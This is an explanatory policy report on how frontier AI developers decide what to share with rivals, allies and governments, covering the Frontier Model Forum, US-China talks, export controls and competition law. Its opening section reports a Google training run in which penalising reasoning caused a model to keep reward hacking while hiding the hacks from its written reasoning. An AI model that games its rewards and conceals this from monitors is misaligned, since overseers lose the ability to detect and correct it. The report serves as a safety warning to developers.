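A leader can also warn others about a mistake without giving them a better training technique. Google did this in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described how a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

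Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the company's analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the report at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
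| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

These figures imply that silent hacking grew even more than the last row suggests. If hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly fourfold. This is only an estimate, because Google measured features associated with hacking and may not have counted every hack.

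Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports the view that the model stopped mentioning hacks because of the penalty, not just because it was trained for longer.

The warning is useful to any developer that reads its models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A rival that learns from it may remain able to catch such behaviour, which also benefits Google if the rival's model would otherwise cause an accident. But the warning doesn't help a rival train a more capable model, apart from sparing it a failed experiment. Its gain is therefore close to 1, which gives a result close to 0 in the score used earlier to compare disclosures.

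OpenAI had published a similar finding in 2025, so most leading developers probably knew the general danger. Google added that a company can make the mistake even when it tries to avoid it. Such details are often the most useful part of an incident report because they help others check their own systems.

Some warnings give away more. If a company reports that a new training method produced a model too dangerous to release, its competitors learn that the method works. Google avoided most of this problem by describing a small side experiment with a familiar kind of penalty. A company with a more sensitive incident could describe the failure and the remedy without explaining what made the model capable.

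### What competing companies exchange

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members share some of these lessons privately. As of June 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from a year later, describes three kinds of information that members share:

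- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting without human control

Sharing a jailbreak usually gives competitors little they could use to build a better model. It lets them protect their own users, and each company can expect similar help in return. The companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would damage the whole industry.

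Information about new capabilities is riskier to share. A company that tells competitors what its unreleased model can do may prompt them to try to develop the same capabilities, as the news of GPT-3 probably did. It would be safer to describe the danger and the relevant safeguards without saying how the model acquired the ability.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets for biology and computer security requests that could have both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum says the exchanges have made members' models safer, but it gives no figures, so each company's contribution is hard to judge. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, notes that the full agreement isn't public, which makes it unclear how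 the Forum would enforce it.

The same comment suggests that companies could use the Forum to share safety research they are unwilling to publish. This could be valuable for methods such as character training, since Redwood Research considers training for safe behaviour the most important thing insiders know. But the recipients would be a company's closest competitors, which are also best able to exploit any capability gains the research enables. Universities and independent safety researchers would still lack access to it. Private sharing therefore suits information about jailbreaks and threats better than training methods.

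The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its May brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) also describes how a developer could voluntarily tell a government agency about a new capability or early results from internal tests. This would give officials time to prepare without informing competitors, provided the agency kept the information confidential.

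*Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary on geopolitical risk, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers. Sharing these methods privately makes more sense than publishing them, because publication would help distillers avoid detection. But the exchange also involves an organisation founded to improve safety in the dispute between the United States and China, which could make Chinese companies less willing to join.

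### Talks between the United States and China

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement resembles the nuclear locks because each side benefits if the other keeps it, and neither had to reveal anything about its AI models.

In 2026, the dispute over distillation put further talks at risk. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported on 24 July that American officials had accused Moonshot AI of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips illegally. In response, Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to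 Chinese models.

The United States and China had planned a dialogue on AI for September. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the dialogue and a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi on 24 September. He thought this would depend on how many Chinese companies the United States punished and how severely.

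The dispute shows that a safe topic is not enough for cooperation. An agreement on incident reports would not have helped Moonshot train its next model, but a quarrel about distillation could still have prevented the meeting. A government that wants both sanctions and safety talks may be able to limit the damage by keeping the talks technical and leaving trade complaints to other officials, though the other side can refuse to separate the two issues.

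The contact between experts at a meeting may matter more than the information they exchange. With the nuclear locks, earlier contact between experts made later cooperation easier. RAND therefore recommends that American experts meet their Chinese counterparts now, even if they only confirm what they already agree on. After a serious AI accident, officials who have never met would have to work out whom to call and whom to believe before they could discuss the accident.

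Academic contacts provide another route. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The data stop before 2023, so they don't cover the recent disputes. China's travel controls and American visa limits may since have made it harder for these researchers to meet.

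## Choosing the recipient, the channel and the legal route

A leader that decides not to publish an input can still give it to one partner, let others use it under supervision or publish it later. These choices can affect the risk as much as the input itself does. They also determine which laws apply, and American law often restricts private sharing with a few organisations more than it restricts publication. Rivals in this section can be companies or states.

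### What recipients can use and pass on

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Recipient | What it can usually use | How likely it is to pass the input on | What usually suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Everything, because it includes the strongest rival | Certain | Inputs that rivals already have, and safety warnings |
| Universities | Datasets and methods that work at small scale | High, because researchers publish and students leave | Work that the leader is happy to see in print |
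| Allied governments | Evaluations, security methods and some large-scale methods | Low for classified material, higher if contractors see it | Threat reports and sensitive tests |
| Lower-income countries | Finished models, courses and local-language data | Moderate, mainly through foreign suppliers | Hosted models and training for engineers |
| Direct competitors | Nearly everything | Low, because they would lose an advantage too | Jailbreaks and incident reports |

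Sharing a secret method with a competitor helps a rival, which the leader wants to avoid, though the competitor will probably keep the method to itself. Universities can rarely use a frontier method at full scale, but their papers and graduates may spread it to someone who can.

Governments can also pass on what they receive for legitimate reasons. An ally may support a national AI company that competes with the leader and see no reason to keep a useful method from it. A lower-income country may hire a foreign company to run its data centre, which could give that company access to what is stored there. Before sending anything valuable, the leader should ask who administers the computers that will hold it.

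A leader can trust a partner with some things and not others. In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favourable country group for exports. The Emirati government and approved companies became eligible for an exception from some licence requirements, but exporters still needed licences to send advanced computing items there.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of partners. If each partner has an independent 5% chance per year of leaking a method, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 23% with five partners. If rivals would find the method in six months anyway, the chance of a leak before then is only about 12%. Private sharing is therefore safest when there are few partners and rivals would soon find the method themselves.

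### Five ways to share

| Channel | Who gets the input | Can the leader reverse it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | No | The leader loses exclusivity at once |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, but later | Yes, until the publication date | Others wait for the benefit |
| Confidential exchange | Named partners | It can stop further sharing, but partners keep what they know | Vetting, contracts and legal advice |
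| Trusted intermediary | Partners, who see only what the intermediary passes on | Partly | A third party holds the secret |
| Supervised use | Approved users, who get results rather than the input | Mostly, by ending access | Staff time and compute for every user |

An intermediary can sometimes answer a question without passing on the input. Suppose two developers want to know whether they have discovered the same training method. Each describes its method to an outside evaluator, who tells them only whether the two match. If the methods match, the developers can discuss them without revealing much. Otherwise, each has learned little about the other's work. But the evaluator now knows both secrets, which makes it an attractive target for spies.

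Supervised use works well for training methods. A partner can send its data and a small model to the leader, which applies its secret method and returns the improved model. The partner gets most of the immediate benefit without learning the method. However, it has to let the leader see its data, which a government may refuse to do. The data trusts and secure research environments described earlier solve a similar problem for data.

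### Opening one component at a time

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues against calling an AI system simply open or closed. It divides a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open than the others, and calls this "differential openness". Some of the examples in the table are inferred from the paper's descriptions.

| Component | Example of partial openness |
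|---|---|
| Compute | Developers rent chips they could not buy |
| Data | A licence allows research but not commercial use |
| Source code | A developer publishes the code that runs a model but not the code that trained it |
| Model weights | Selected research institutes get controlled access |
| System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives | A developer publishes the instructions but keeps the weights private |
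| Operational controls and records | A developer publishes a description of the model but not its usage logs |
| Applications | Outsiders can build add-ons for a closed chatbot |
| People | Outside experts test a model before release |

Licences can also restrict who may use a shared input. Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission to use them. This lets Meta legally exclude its largest competitors while leaving the models open to nearly everyone else. The restriction does less to stop a rival willing to ignore the licence.

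Nobel and colleagues recommend that policymakers identify which component matters most for their goal, find out who controls it, and then decide how open it should be. Policymakers also have to consider how the components interact. For example, an open application that relies on a closed model inherits that model's restrictions. Nobel and colleagues want rules that governments can revise, because some of these effects are hard to predict.

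The published paper applies this approach to liability, competition, intellectual property, trade and government support, but mostly sets out questions for further research. An August 2025 draft, *Unbundling AI Openness*, promised policymakers a "playbook" and did not list applications as a separate component. The published version is rightly more cautious, because the best setting for one component depends on all the others.

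A leader worried about rivals can use the list to review the options, but it is less useful for choosing between them because it doesn't measure how much a rival would gain. It also has no separate entry for training methods. A secret reinforcement-learning recipe may be spread across source code, internal records and engineers' heads, so a leader could keep the code closed and still lose the recipe through a staff exchange.

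They identify a perverse incentive in liability law. Releasing weights "as is" gives up control over them, which makes it harder for injured people to show that the developer caused the harm, while a developer that keeps control and publishes its safety records gives them evidence to use in court. The least reversible way to share a model may therefore carry the least legal risk.

### American rules on methods and know-how

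The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they exclude published information, the results of fundamental research, teaching in university catalogue courses, and information in open patents. They also exclude certain work on technical standards, and this exclusion could help American experts discuss safety protocols with Chinese experts.

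Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A developer can meet this condition through a subscription open to anyone, a public library or unlimited distribution at a conference. A paper on a public website would normally qualify, but one shared only with ten partners under a confidentiality agreement would not.

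Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Its results fall outside the rules if the researchers intend to publish them. However, under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), this exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work. For example, if a company lends a university a secret, controlled chip design for an open study, the university can publish its findings freely, but the company may still need a licence to show the design to a foreign team member.

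The company may need that licence even if the whole team works in California. The rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would usually count as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

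Most conversations about AI don't require a licence. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say a licence may be needed for technologies on the Commerce Control List. That list has detailed entries for advanced chips but apparently no general entry for methods of training language models. Exporters can send unlisted technology to most countries without a licence, but restrictions apply to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and some military uses. A leading company can't assume that a method is safe to share because the law allows it, since the rules were not designed to protect one company's advantage over another.

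A government that wanted to stop developers from publishing AI models would face further obstacles. In the *Bernstein* cases of the 1990s, federal courts treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment, though an appeals court later withdrew its opinion. Nobel and colleagues say it is uncertain whether this protection extends to weights. They also point out that developers publish on websites accessible worldwide, so a ban on exporting open models would in practice stop developers from publishing them at home too.

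### Model weights since November 2026

The United States no longer has a special export control for model weights. The January 2025 AI diffusion rule had created one for the most advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted all open-weight models.

The control never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026) that the rule was still legally in force. It also found that the announcement itself counted as a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

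On 19 November 2026, a new rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so officials may still change parts of it. BIS's announcement (2026) mentions only remote access to chips, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed the change for weights.

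The same rule tightened controls on compute. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, the type of chip the K2 Team used. American law now makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster than to download a finished model.

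### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26. The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

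AsiaOne reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This matters a great deal for companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which regularly publish their models. But the exemption would be narrower than the American one. An American company can generally take an unpublished method outside the export rules by publishing it, while a Chinese company might still need a licence, though perhaps a simpler one, to publish a restricted method for the first time.

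The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through application programming interfaces, and those customers could collect the models' outputs for distillation. It would therefore protect methods and weights better than it would protect against distillation.

China's revised export-control catalogue was still a draft when Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, described its restrictions as already in place, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. Chinese officials call the revision routine and say it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and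 Solar Techs* (2026). Even so, a foreign laboratory negotiating a joint project with a Chinese developer should plan for the possibility that the developer will need a licence before the project ends.

### Competition law

Competition law matters most when the recipient is a competitor. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrain competition. Exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement, and can sometimes break the law by itself. The riskiest information to share is about future prices, costs, production plans and pay. For AI developers, release dates and planned spending on compute probably also belong on this list.

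Technical warnings are much safer. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to violate competition law by sharing cyber threat information in a properly designed way, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to warnings about most jailbreaks, but it applies less well to a warning that reveals what an unreleased model can do and when it will go on sale.

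Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to hold back their technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a standard design for the opening through which drivers refill the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

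This distinction could also apply to AI developers. A common format for incident reports resembles the standard opening, but an agreement to develop AI at half speed looks more like the agreement that led to the fines. The developers could argue that slower development makes everyone safer, but without a government's approval they would be taking a serious legal risk.

Staff exchanges raise another problem, because companies compete for employees as well as customers. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. In 2015, four of the six completed a $415 million settlement with employees. Two AI companies that exchange engineers may be able to agree on a short, narrow hiring restriction if the exchange requires it, but a general promise not to hire from each other would be legally dangerous.

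An intermediary can reduce these risks by collecting information from several companies and reporting only totals. American guidance for health care once protected such surveys if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined at least five organisations, none with more than a quarter of the total. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees protection, but its conditions remain a sensible starting point. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so it could barely meet the five-organisation minimum.

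### A request from an allied laboratory

Suppose a public laboratory in an allied country asks an American developer, the leader, for a dataset in the country's language, a reinforcement-learning recipe and a six-month staff exchange. The laboratory has 40 researchers and 500 chips, and wants to build an assistant for public services. The leader's main rival is a foreign company with a tenth as much compute.

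The table uses the earlier score for comparing disclosures, which multiplies the logarithm of the rival's gain by the probability that the rival lacks the input and by the number of months it would save. For private channels, the score is also multiplied by the chance the input reaches the rival. A leak is assumed to happen, on average, halfway through the ten months the rival would otherwise need to discover the recipe. All the numbers are invented.

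| What the leader does | Gain to the rival | Probability that the rival lacks the input | Chance that it reaches the rival | Months saved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the dataset | 1.01 | 90% | 100% | 12 | 0.11 |
| Publishes the recipe | 1.5 | 80% | 100% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Gives the laboratory the recipe in confidence | 1.5 | 80% | 15% | 5 | 0.24 |
| Uses the recipe on the laboratory's behalf | 1.5 | 80% | 2% | 5 | 0.03 |
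| Hosts visitors on the team that developed the recipe | 1.5 | 80% | 25% | 5 | 0.41 |
| Hosts visitors on the language team | 1.5 | 80% | 3% | 5 | 0.05 |

The dataset contains 2 billion tokens, but the leader has permission to redistribute only 1.6 billion of them. The leader trains two small models that are identical except that only one is trained with those 1.6 billion tokens. The data raises the score on a test in the national language from 52% to 61% but makes no measurable difference in mathematics or programming. The leader therefore publishes the 1.6 billion tokens. Publication also helps other laboratories, and the leader doesn't have to check what this laboratory does with its copy.

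The recipe is a harder case because if the laboratory gets it, other allies will probably ask for it too. Giving it to the laboratory alone, in confidence, scores only 0.24, which looks acceptable. If the leader gave it to eight laboratories, each with an independent 15% chance of leaking it to the rival, the chance of at least one leak would be 73%. The leader therefore offers to use the recipe on the laboratory's own model and tasks instead of handing it over. This takes 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, and a month of an engineer's time.

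Under this arrangement, the laboratory gets a better assistant but depends on the leader for the next version, which is a drawback if its government wants technological independence. The leader should therefore reconsider the arrangement after six months, when the recipe may be much less exclusive.

The leader accepts the staff exchange but chooses the project carefully. Two visitors join the language team, and one of the leader's engineers goes to the laboratory. The visitors write 3,000 test questions in their language, which the leader could not easily have written itself. They can't work on the laboratory's training job because they would see the recipe there. The leader also checks their citizenship and residency before they see any controlled technology, such as details of advanced chips.

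| Request | Decision | Conditions | Signs that the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language dataset | Publish 1.6 billion tokens | Remove personal data and leave out the filter settings | Models trained on it improve at mathematics or programming, or a rights holder objects |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Use it for the laboratory, but don't share it | Limit the number of training runs and review after six months | The laboratory's requests seem designed to reveal the recipe, or a rival publishes an equivalent |
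| Staff exchange | Accept for six months | Restrict access to one project and include a right to cancel | Visitors keep asking for unrelated files, or the laboratory starts a project with the rival |

The leader can respond to some of these signs within days by ending the exchange or stopping the training runs. It can't withdraw the dataset, so evidence that sharing it was a mistake would only help with the next request. If a rival publishes an equivalent recipe after three months, the leader has been too cautious and should share its own version with the laboratory without waiting for the review.
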